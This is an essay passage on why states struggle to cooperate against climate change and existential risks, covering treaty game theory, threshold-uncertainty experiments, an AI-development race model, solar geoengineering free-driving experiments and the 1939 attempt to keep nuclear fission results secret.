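International law requires states to keep the treaties they join, but that rule alone doesn't make their promises credible. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* models two countries that promise to match each other's emission cuts. If both are free to go back on their word, the promises are "cheap talk", and each country cuts only as much as it would have alone.

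According to the economist Scott Barrett, in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), a climate treaty must attract broad participation, make its members comply and still require large cuts. Negotiators can easily write a treaty that does one or two of these things. Almost every country joined the UN's framework convention on climate change, and all of them complied with it, because it didn't require anyone to reduce emissions. The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut emissions by about 5% on average, and the United States refused to ratify it. Canada ratified it, but in 2005 its emissions were 30% above its target. After the American refusal, Canada and Japan would ratify only if they got generous credit for the carbon their land absorbs, so the treaty kept them as members by requiring less of them.

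Barrett contrasts this with a trade dispute. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel. The World Trade Organization ruled against them, and its rules then allowed the European Union to retaliate. The EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive products, such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

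The threat worked because the EU had good reason to carry it out and the United States had good reason to stay in the WTO. But Welsh (2022) reports in *International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic* that only a small minority of international arrangements include punishments. A trade penalty may also be too weak to stop a state from doing something it considers vital to its survival.

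### Barrett's treaty games

Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, uses simple games to distinguish cases where states need an enforcer from those where they don't.

Suppose each of ten countries can spend 1 unit on cutting emissions, and each cut is worth 0.3 to every country. The world gains 3 for every unit spent, but the country that spends it gets back only 0.3. With a disease such as smallpox, by contrast, a country pays to eliminate the disease at home, but the main benefit comes when the disease is gone everywhere and the country can stop vaccinating. The table shows what one country gains or loses in each case.

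| | All ten cooperate | Only this country holds out | Only this country cooperates | Nobody cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | 2.0 | 2.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 2.0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |

Own numbers, chosen to fit Barrett's conditions.

The two games differ in only one number. A country is better off staying out while the other nine cut their emissions, so it needs outside pressure to cooperate. A country that fails to eliminate a disease prevents eradication for everyone, including itself, so it wants to eliminate the disease once it is confident that the others will. Game theorists call the first a prisoners' dilemma and the second a coordination game. Barrett concludes that states struggle with the first and find the second relatively easy.

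A treaty can solve part of the dilemma. In Barrett's model, countries first decide whether to join, and the members then cut emissions only if doing so benefits them as a group. With the numbers above, that takes four members, because four cuts bring each member 1.2, and each member's own cut costs it 1. If one left, the other three would stop cutting, so no member wants to leave. But joining would cost a fifth country 1 and bring it only 0.3 more, so it stays out. Each member gains 0.2, while each outsider gains 1.2 without cutting. The world gains 8 units out of a possible 20.

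If each cut were worth 0.6 to every country instead of 0.3, cooperation would be far more valuable, but the treaty would achieve a smaller share of what was possible. Two members would then be enough to make cutting worthwhile, so only two would join, and the world would gain 10 units out of a possible 50. Members can only punish a country for leaving by stopping their own cuts, which also hurts them. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* makes the same point about coalitions of this kind.

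Trade restrictions can turn the dilemma into a coordination game. Suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that each country loses 0.2 for every country it can't trade with. A country is worse off joining while there are few members, but once seven of the ten countries have joined, the other three gain by joining too. The difficulty is getting the first seven to join. Barrett uses a model like this to explain the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) find that linking trade to another problem can at best turn that problem into a coordination game.

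### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Fear of a catastrophe can have the same effect as a trade ban. If everyone knows exactly how much restraint it takes to avoid disaster, and each country's share is essential, no country gains by falling short. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) shows that a treaty can then coordinate countries easily, as long as avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs. But if nobody knows how much restraint is needed, coordination typically collapses.

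*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment in which groups cooperated just as well when they didn't know how bad a catastrophe would be, but cooperation broke down when they didn't know how much they had to contribute to prevent it. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) measures how uncertain the required contribution has to be before cooperation breaks down.

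The experiment involved 500 students in Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1 for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying chips, the students announced a target for the group and pledged an individual amount, though neither was binding. Some groups knew the threshold was 150 chips. The others knew only a range around 150, and a computer picked the exact number after they had contributed.

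| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but in the third row, where the range was only ten chips wider, catastrophe was certain for every group.

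The sudden change fits the theory. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold could be anywhere between 145 and 155, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 140 to 160, one more chip lowers the chance by only 5 points, which is worth €0.75, so the buyer loses money even though the group still benefits. Buying stops being worthwhile for the buyer once the range is wider than 15.8 chips (€15 divided by €0.95).

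Better science might therefore help, if it arrives early enough and is precise enough. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a ten-round version with 240 people in groups of six. With a known threshold of $120, 90% of the groups contributed enough. When the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% reached $120. Some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84 to $156 made little difference, and 40% of those groups reached $120. When the warning narrowed it to $108 to $132, 70% did, although with ten groups in each condition this improvement could have been due to chance. Only 20% of these groups contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

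Existential risks look worse than the worst condition in these experiments, because nobody knows how dangerous a virus or a machine has to be before it could end civilisation, and nobody can find out by crossing that threshold. But there is some hope in the theory, because a larger loss makes restraint worthwhile under wider uncertainty. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, buying chips would have been worthwhile with any range up to 158 chips, which includes the widest one in the experiment. Human extinction is a large enough loss to justify restraint under very wide uncertainty, even for a selfish state.

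That hope depends on states agreeing that there is a threshold and roughly where it might be. The students all had the same correct range, but governments would each make their own estimate. A government that placed the threshold far beyond anything it was planning would see no reason to stop, so the unilateralist's curse would return. The students could also make up for a selfish member by buying more chips, whereas restraint elsewhere can't make up for one laboratory that releases a deadly virus.

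### Checking on each other

A state will hesitate to restrain itself if it can't tell whether others are doing the same. Within a country, an inspector can enter a factory with the law's backing, and a court can order a company to hand over its records. Between countries, verifying that a state is keeping an agreement normally requires that state's consent. Welsh notes that expert inspectors are never fully independent if they work for an organisation that states created. The World Health Organization, for example, depends on governments to report outbreaks, and this caused problems in the first months of COVID-19.

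Verification doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. In the emissions example, a country that secretly stops cutting gains 0.7 a year. If the others respond to a discovered breach by suspending their own cuts for a year, the cheating country loses 2. Cheating then leaves it worse off on average if the chance of discovery is above 35%. If the others suspend their cuts for five years, the threshold falls to 7%.

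Threats of this kind keep many agreements going. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the example of two countries that leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could shoot down the other's. But such threats work only if the other side can still retaliate after a breach. If a single breach could cause an existential catastrophe, or give the state that cheated a permanent military advantage, inspectors would have to discover it before it was complete, and a 7% chance of discovery would be of little use.

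### Fear of being exploited

A company that gives up a dangerous product may lose money, but the police still protect it from its competitors, while a state that gives up a weapon has no such protection. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, an essay that applies international relations theory to these problems, describes a pessimistic school called realism. In this view, states have to look after their own survival because no authority stands above them, and they can never be sure what others intend. The result is the security dilemma, in which one state arms to defend itself, its neighbour can't tell whether it is preparing to attack and arms as well, and both end up less safe.

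This fear can prevent cooperation even in the eradication game, where nobody gains by holding out. A country that cooperates gains 2 if the other nine do the same and loses 0.7 if any of them doesn't. It should cooperate only if it thinks there is at least a 26% chance that all nine will. If the nine decide independently, each has to be about 86% likely to cooperate. If being the only one to disarm could mean military defeat, and the country counts this as a loss of 10, the chance that all nine cooperate must be at least 83%, so each has to be 98% likely to do so.

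Barrett says that states want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute", according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, but public pledges don't seem to provide much. In a laboratory game described in the article, "naming and shaming" encouraged players to promise more, but they mostly contributed less than they had promised and barely more than they would have without it.

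Other schools are more hopeful than the realists. Institutionalists point out that states deal with each other repeatedly and can link issues, for example by threatening tariffs if a partner breaks an arms agreement. Constructivists argue that states' ideas of their own interests can change. Great powers once thought they needed colonies, and few would say so today. Both processes take time, which may be a problem if a dangerous technology develops before states come to trust each other.

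### What a race does to safety

The fear of falling behind also affects how carefully states develop a technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

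Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Capabilities are random, with every value from 0 to a maximum, μ, equally likely. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its precautions slightly becomes more likely to win. The cost is a greater risk of disaster, but only if the team would have won anyway, and one of n equal teams wins 1/n of the time. These effects balance when every team chooses a safety level of

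s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams, enmity of 1 and μ of 2, each team chooses 0.4, and there is a 60% chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's.

| | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
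| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Chance of disaster. Own calculations from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = 2.

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. An exception can occur when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, so if skill matters enough, adding teams can reduce the danger by making a weak team less likely to win.

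Surprisingly, teams may take more risks when they know how they compare with their rivals. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take a risk to catch up, and a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. Inspectors who check whether a rival is keeping an agreement may add to this danger by also revealing its progress. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Inspections that cover a rival's precautions but not its progress would avoid some of the problem, if the two can be separated.

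The teams in this model create a high risk of disaster even though they all know the exact odds, and as a group they gain nothing from it. If someone forced every team to take full precautions, the most capable team would still win, and there would be no disaster. One government could impose a safety standard on five companies, or merge them. Five states would have to agree on the standard, and each would worry that another was secretly ignoring it.

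### Who gains and who pays

Even states that trust each other have to decide who gives up what. Fearon therefore thinks it is misleading to sort international problems into dilemmas and coordination games. Almost every agreement begins with bargaining, because there are many ways to write a treaty and each state prefers a different one. Enforcement becomes the problem only after states have agreed on terms.

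When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce, because a state that cheats has more to lose. But it can also be harder to reach, because states will have to live with the terms for longer and so have more reason to hold out for better ones. Fearon suggests that this explains the early arms competition of the Cold War better than theories that consider only enforcement.

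Bargaining is harder when a threat affects countries unequally. Welsh points out that rich countries could do a good deal to protect themselves from COVID-19 whatever happened elsewhere, despite the common claim that no one was safe until everyone was safe. They mainly wanted other countries to report outbreaks quickly, while poorer countries wanted money and equipment, since early information is of little use to a country that can't act on it. Welsh therefore sees the main difficulty as a conflict over distribution, where many others have seen free riding. An existential catastrophe would affect everyone, so unequal exposure should be less of a problem. But the burden of preventing one could still be very unequal, since the country that leads in a technology loses the most if it is banned.

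Within a country, a government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. States can also make side payments to each other. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, gave Russia surplus emission rights that it could sell, and Russia joined. But realists doubt that payments work in security matters, where a state cares about its position relative to its rivals. A state may refuse an agreement that makes both sides richer if it also makes its rival stronger.

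Any deal must also survive politics at home. An agreement between ten states needs enough public support in all ten at once, while a national law needs it in only one. Canada's government ratified Kyoto without adopting the policies needed to comply, and the next government abandoned the target. Welsh describes populist pressure within countries as an increasing brake on cooperation, although domestic groups can also shame a government into keeping its word. The steel dispute shows that voters can help enforce an agreement, since the European threat was aimed at an American election.

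### Hard to join, easy to leave

Other treaties, like the test ban treaty, let their members withdraw. *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* reports that many governments find it easier to leave an environmental agreement than to join one. Canada, which had already abandoned the Kyoto Protocol, withdrew in 2013 from both the UN convention against desertification and an organisation for the tropical timber trade. A company can't withdraw from a country's laws in this way, though it can move abroad.

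*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) examines this asymmetry among countries that link their carbon markets. Forming an agreement requires every member's consent, but any one member can end it. Heitzig proves that a global agreement still lasts once countries reach it. Any smaller agreement that a country might want to break up existed before the global one, so the country could have ended it then. If it had preferred that outcome, it wouldn't have signed the global agreement.

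The harder problem is reaching a global agreement at all. Countries divide the gains relative to whatever arrangements are in force when they sign, so a country that dislikes the current arrangements has a reason to wait for better ones. A global agreement always forms eventually if there are three countries or if countries are impatient enough. Nobody has proved that one must form among four or more patient countries. They might keep forming and dissolving smaller agreements forever, though Heitzig shows that they couldn't do so on a fixed schedule.

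Patience makes agreement harder to reach because patient countries lose little by waiting, which is close to Fearon's point about hard bargaining. Faster negotiations wouldn't necessarily help, for the same reason, since a country loses little by rejecting one offer if the next comes in a few minutes.

Heitzig's encouraging result about lasting agreements calls for some caution, because the model assumes that the benefits of each arrangement never change and that countries can pay each other any amount. Real governments lose elections, receive new evidence and change their minds. The model also assumes that one exit ends the whole agreement, so it doesn't cover a country that leaves while the rest carry on, as happened with Kyoto. If each of ten members has a 1% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all ten are still members after ten years is only 37%. Losing one member is a setback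 for an emissions treaty, but it could be catastrophic if the treaty bans something that a single state could use to destroy civilisation.

### Safety as a global public good

Reducing an existential risk benefits every country and all future generations, but the government that pays for it answers only to its own living citizens. Economists call this kind of safety a global public good because no country can keep the benefit to itself. Countries are therefore tempted to free ride by letting others pay.

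Suppose a safety measure lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000. Counting only people alive today, it saves about 800,000 lives on average. If the United States considered only Americans, it would count about 34,000 of them, and a country of half a million people would count 50. Small countries therefore have little reason to pay, and even the largest ones ignore most of the benefit. These figures also leave out future people, who could be far more numerous and can't vote or negotiate.

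Writers on existential risk disagree about which of these gaps matters more. If the United States cared equally about everyone alive, it would value the measure about 24 times as much. If it cared equally about future generations, it might value it many thousands of times as much. This suggests that neglecting future generations is the bigger problem, and a world government that cared only about living people would neglect them too.

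But 34,000 lives is already a strong reason to act. A world government that faced a 1% or even a 10% chance of destroying society would surely delay the technology responsible and spend heavily on making it safe, just to protect people alive today. On this view, the main obstacle is rivalry. States see a rival's lead as a disaster of its own, like the teams with high enmity in the race model, so they take risks that a world government would not accept. Caring more about the future doesn't necessarily help, since it also raises the value of controlling that future. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists argued for a preventive war because they feared that totalitarianism could last for a very long time.

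Ordinary carelessness, however, may be more dangerous than rivalry between states. Companies tolerate mistakes because safety reduces profits, and regulators fail to stop them. Governments don't reliably serve even their own countries' interests. The American response to the coronavirus, for example, arguably failed both the public and the politicians who wanted to be re-elected. If carelessness is the main danger, better regulation in the few most capable countries would remove much of the risk without a treaty. But those countries would be tempted to relax their regulations as soon as they feared falling behind, if the main danger is rivalry.

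## What does solar geoengineering show about acting alone?

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Unlike cutting emissions, which is expensive, it looks cheap enough for one country to do alone. In the best-studied method, aircraft would release sulfate into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above most of the weather, and the particles would block about 1% of incoming sunlight.

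Volcanoes sometimes cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, the average surface temperature fell by about 0.5°C for a year or two and then recovered. Cooling from particles released deliberately would also fade, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. Weitzman cites an estimate of around $8 billion a year for this, far less than the cost of cutting emissions. Particles would also work much faster than cutting emissions, because about 70% of the extra carbon dioxide would still be in the air a century after all emissions stopped.

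The particles would not stop the oceans from becoming more acidic, and they could damage the ozone layer, change regional weather and weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions. But because they are cheap, they became the standard example of acting alone, and Bostrom and colleagues used them in their story of the twenty nations. Weitzman thought that any determined country with even a medium-sized economy could put up a sunshade if nobody opposed it.

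### Wrong about the facts, or wanting something else

A country might start solar geoengineering because it overestimates the global benefit, as in the unilateralist's curse, or because it wants a cooler planet than its neighbours do, as a free driver would. The benefit is easy to overestimate. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, writes that after six decades of research nobody can say whether the world could ever use the method responsibly or should rule it out. Gruener's plan for finding out lists 45 research activities.

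What a government can learn from other governments' refusal to use solar geoengineering depends on their reasons. An optimistic government should doubt its own estimate if the others thought the technology would be bad for the world. But if they refused because a cooler climate would hurt their own farmers, their refusal is no evidence about harvests in a country that wants more cooling.

Better research should help governments agree on what solar geoengineering would do, but it could also increase their disagreement about how much cooling they want. A government that learns exactly how much cooling would save its monsoon may become more determined to get it.

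### Weitzman's voting rule

Weitzman looked for the best compromise between countries that want different amounts of cooling, and for a voting rule that would produce it. In his model, every person has an ideal level of cooling. Each unit above that ideal causes the person a loss of λ, and each unit below it causes a loss of 1 − λ. If λ is 3/4, for example, a unit too much is three times as bad as a unit too little.

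Suppose the world considers raising the level by one small step, and a share s of people want more cooling. The step reduces the loss of each of these people by 1 − λ per unit and increases everyone else's by λ. The average change in loss per unit is therefore

λ(1 − s) − (1 − λ)s = λ − s

When s is greater than λ, this is negative and the step is an improvement. The total loss is therefore lowest if the world raises the level until no more than a share λ of people want it higher. A vote leads to that level without anyone calculating it if an increase needs the support of a share λ and a decrease needs only 1 − λ. When λ is 1/2, this is ordinary majority rule.

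The table applies the rule to six countries of equal size whose ideal levels are 2, 2, 6, 6, 10 and 10.

| Level of cooling | How the countries get there | Total loss if λ = 1/2 | Total loss if λ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody cools the planet | 18 | 9 |
| 2 | Increases need three quarters of the votes | 12 | 6 |
| 6 | Increases need half of the votes | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | The free drivers decide | 12 | 18 |

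Own calculations from Weitzman's model.

All six countries want a level of at least 2. Four (67%) want to raise it to 6, which is enough under majority rule but not under a three-quarters rule. Only two want to raise it to 10, but without a vote they can impose that level on the other four.

Free driving isn't always worse than no geoengineering. In this example, if too much and too little cooling are equally bad, the amount of cooling free drivers choose causes a loss of 12, compared with 18 if nobody acts. If too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, free driving causes twice the loss of doing nothing. The two outcomes are equally bad when too much cooling is 1.5 times as bad (λ = 0.6), so the case for a complete ban depends on how dangerous overcooling is.

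Weitzman proposed a λ of 3/4, which he called somewhat arbitrary. A world assembly would decide on the level of cooling, perhaps with votes proportional to population. It would have an executive to penalise countries that disobeyed and a court to settle disputes. India and China together have about 35% of the world's people, so under this rule they could block any increase and force any decrease.

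He thought free driving might be "ever-so-slightly easier" to govern than free riding, because there are no large costs to divide. Countries have to agree on who will cut how much before they can vote on a global emissions target, but with cheap solar geoengineering they only have to agree on how much of it to use.

Weitzman acknowledged that his proof requires every country to have the same λ, and he called the proposal almost surely naive because international votes have rarely been binding. He had no good answer to why a country would accept the limits on its sovereignty. The free driver has the least reason to accept them. In the example, the two countries that could have had a level of 10 would get 2. The others could pay them to accept this, but then there would be costs to divide after all. Weitzman's best hope was that countries would agree on λ before any of them knew whether it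 would want the most cooling.

### Free drivers in the laboratory

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested the free-driver theory on 144 students in Bologna. The students decided in teams of two, partly because national decisions are also collective. The instructions never mentioned the climate and called cooling "production". Every team had an ideal level of 2, 6 or 10, and everyone knew these levels. The teams played ten rounds in pairs with different ideals, then fifteen rounds in groups of six with the same ideals as the countries in the table. In each round a team earned

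150 − 4 × |g| − 10 × |G − G*|

where g is the team's own production, G is the total for the group and G* is the team's ideal. The vertical bars mean that a shortfall costs as much as an excess of the same size. Producing a unit costs a team 4 and gains it 10 while the total is below its ideal. A team that wants 10 should therefore keep producing until the total reaches 10, though the group of six as a whole earns most at a total of 6.

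In the groups of six, the average total was 9.8, and the teams that wanted 10 supplied 86% of it. The groups earned 82% of the best possible amount, slightly less than the 87% that theory predicted. Because each team began every round with 150, a group that produced nothing would still have earned 75%, so free driving achieved only about a quarter of what cooling could have added.

Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, ran a similar game with 192 students in Wyoming, who played as individuals in groups of three with new partners every round. The average total was 10.01, although the best total was again 6. The two studies agree on the main result but differ on who produced the total. In Wyoming, the player who wanted 10 supplied only 64% of it, because the other two also produced some, although in theory they should have produced nothing.

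Abatayo and colleagues had suggested that inequality might make free driving worse, but in Wyoming, giving players unequal amounts of money slightly lowered the average total, to 9.15. Cherry and colleagues also tried a version in which only the largest single contribution counted, which may be more realistic if one country's aircraft can do all the geoengineering. The average level was 9.48, and players spent another 6 units on contributions that had no effect.

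These are good tests of free driving, although the Bologna percentages are rough because they come from only six groups of six teams. The tests provide no evidence about the unilateralist's curse, because every player knew exactly which level was best for them.

### When others can undo the cooling

In half of the Bologna sessions, teams could also remove each other's production, much as a country might release a gas that warms the planet. In theory, the teams that want 10 would produce the maximum of 15 each, the teams that want 2 would remove 15 each, and the middle teams would bring the total to 6. The groups would reach the right level but waste so much effort that they would earn only 67% of the best possible amount.

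They actually earned 34%. The average total was 5.97, almost the best level of 6, but the total was exactly 6 in only about 4% of cases. It was zero or lower in 23% of cases and 15 or higher in 16%. These swings cost the groups 44% of the best possible earnings, twice as much as the wasted effort did. Abatayo and colleagues suggest that teams avoided extreme choices to prevent escalation, which made it harder for everyone to guess the total. The swings became smaller with experience but never disappeared.

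| The team's ideal | Nobody cools | Free driving | Teams can undo each other's cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 70 | 33 |
| 6 | 90 | 109 | 67 |
| 10 | 50 | 115 | 23 |

Average earnings per round in groups of six. The figures for no cooling are own calculations from the payoff formula.

Every kind of team did worse than they would have if nobody had cooled. Cherry and colleagues found much the same in Wyoming, where the average total was close to 6 but players earned only 25% to 50% of the best possible amount.

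A threat to undo the cooling might work better than undoing it. Parker, Horton and Keith, in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, imagine a state that knows another will cancel the effect if it cools the planet. The first state then has no reason to start. The numbers in the table fit this argument, since a team that wanted 10 earned 23 when others countered the cooling and would have earned 50 if nobody had cooled. But the teams in Bologna chose at the same time and could not talk to other teams, so none could make such a threat.

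The threat to undo the cooling would be credible only if doing so cost little compared with the harm it prevented, had mild side effects and wore off about as quickly as the particles do. Sulphur hexafluoride is a very strong greenhouse gas, but it stays in the air for more than 3,000 years, so releasing enough to undo the cooling would keep warming the planet long after the particles were gone. Difluoromethane, which lasts about five years, is a better candidate. Nobody has shown that any substance meets all three conditions.

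If a technology for counteracting solar geoengineering existed, every state able to use it would have a veto over the cooling. This could force a would-be free driver to negotiate, but it would also let a single state block a plan that almost all the others wanted, as in the spoiler case. States that misjudged each other's resolve could also end up in a contest between cooling and warming that affected every other country.

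### Could one country really do it?

Several scholars think the danger of one country acting alone is overstated, because countries face obstacles that students in a laboratory don't, such as having to build aircraft and worry about another country's navy. According to Parker and colleagues, Edward Parson and Lia Ernst argue that only the most advanced states could sustain solar geoengineering. Joshua Horton argues that states depend on each other too much for one of them to succeed alone.

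The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so, the argument goes, a country would have to keep flying for decades, from known airfields and in view of other countries. It would need money, aircraft and the power to protect them from sanctions, sabotage and military attack. The usual cost estimates may also be too low, perhaps by a factor of ten. On this view, India would not start a programme that changed China's weather without China's agreement, because that would risk a war.

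*Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) examines a programme to cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century, which would take at least a hundred specialised aircraft. Ten states have the technical ability to do this, but only the United States and China could do it alone against strong opposition.

Having fewer capable actors weakens the curse. In the original model, the chance that at least one actor launches the harmful initiative falls from 97% with twenty actors to 29% with two. But the two remaining countries are the ones others would find hardest to stop. Parker and colleagues think that sanctions or the threat of force might deter a small state, but that military action against a great power might be too dangerous for anyone to threaten credibly. Several middle-sized states could also act together and might withstand pressure that would stop any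 one of them. The rest of the world might not consider this any more legitimate than one state acting alone.

International law would not be much of an obstacle either. The think tank CFG points out that no treaty covers the deliberate release of particles into the stratosphere for peaceful purposes. States have a general duty not to damage each other's environment, but it is hard to enforce. A country that suffered a drought, for example, would have to prove that the particles caused it.

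Reynolds and Wagner offer a dissenting view about who could act. *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* explores whether groups outside government could cool the planet with large numbers of small high-altitude balloons. Closing a few airfields would not stop such a project, but a government that objected could arrest people launching balloons from its territory. CFG thinks a lasting programme would need at least tacit government approval.

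Other countries can also make a free driver want less cooling by cutting their own emissions. *International Climate Agreements under the Threat of Solar Geoengineering* (McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues, 2024) models a country whose preferred amount of cooling depends on how far global emission cuts fall short. If the free driver's geoengineering would seriously harm other countries, they have an extra reason to cut emissions, and more of them may join a climate treaty. In some cases they cut enough to prevent the geoengineering. The threat of too much cooling can therefore ease the older problem of countries doing too little to cut emissions, though treaties still bring only small gains in the paper's examples.

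The sceptics are probably right about small states and rich individuals. Their case is weaker for the great powers, which other states can't easily threaten. It also depends on features of geoengineering that many existential risks lack. Cooling the planet is slow and visible, and Parker and colleagues expect that two states could negotiate for months or even years before either one's actions strongly affected the climate. If the first flights were a mistake, the country could stop and the particles would soon be gone, although stopping after decades would bring back all the warming they had held off. If a laboratory secretly released a dangerous virus, its neighbours would not have that time to object.

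### What companies and governments have done

The most visible recent activity has come from private investors and research groups. Stardust, a start-up, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as its customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). That is about 1% of the cost of a single year of cooling implied by the $8 billion estimate. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on intervening in the climate. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had called for an end to public funding of solar geoengineering research. The field is still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

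Governments have moved more cautiously, but they are paying attention. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded a project on the geopolitics of reflecting sunlight, which supported part of the work for *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* (Möller and Young). Kelkar (2026) writes in *Weather sovereignty* that Washington and Beijing have begun to treat changing the atmosphere as a matter of national security. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) sees states and companies increasingly seeking strategic advantage while rules lag behind.

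A simulated negotiation over solar geoengineering at Queen Mary University of London ended in war, and rivalry between the states proved a bigger obstacle than the technology, as Kowal (2026) reports in *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny*. Players in a simulation risk nothing by escalating, so this is weak evidence about what real governments would do.

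So far these events fit the sceptics' view better than the idea that one country will set the global temperature alone. Raising money and holding summits fall far short of cooling the planet, and a company that hopes to sell to governments is not planning to act without them. But the absence of a free driver proves little while the technology is immature and warming has not yet made any capable country desperate. If a company sold a finished system, more states could also join the ten that Horton and colleagues count as technically capable.

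The talk of national security is more worrying, because it comes from the United States and China, the two countries that could act over everyone else's objections. Horton and colleagues conclude that much depends on how far the two agree. Two governments should reach an understanding more easily than twenty, but each has reason to fear the other's control of the climate, even if both would prefer the same temperature.

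## When have states restrained dangerous technologies together?

No government has yet had to dissuade another from deliberately cooling the planet, but scientists and governments have made joint attempts to restrain other technologies, with mixed results. An early attempt in 1939 involved no governments and failed because one laboratory refused to take part.

### The fission secret

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If the split also released neutrons, these could split more atoms in a chain reaction that might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York who had fled the Nazis, wanted laboratories outside the dictatorships to stop publishing such results. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart reconstructed what happened from private papers and interviews.

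Very few people could do the decisive experiment. Weart found only two teams looking for these neutrons in this way, Szilard and Enrico Fermi's at Columbia University and Frédéric Joliot's in Paris, although physicists assumed that laboratories everywhere were looking for them.

Szilard and Fermi sincerely disagreed about the danger. Both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, and Szilard thought it meant preparing for the worst. Fermi's first reply to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" In March he met Szilard and Edward Teller, who wanted to keep the results secret. Fermi still disagreed, but said this was a democracy, accepted the majority's view and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers.

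Szilard's friends then telegraphed Paris with a plan. Laboratories would still send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its work, and Niels Bohr went along with the plan although he doubted that a bomb was possible.

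Joliot refused. His team disliked secrecy in principle and thought nuclear power was much closer than nuclear weapons. They also expected someone else to publish, which could lose them the money to develop that power. As far as they knew, only two refugees were behind the plan. Fermi had written to Joliot in February without mentioning secrecy, and Weart thinks a supporting letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the plan more plausible. An American news release had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the French discovery, so the secret seemed to be out. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American history, gives a simpler explanation, that Joliot apparently refused because of a single published letter.

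On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each split released three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. German physicists wrote to their education ministry and war office, and the paper may have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union.

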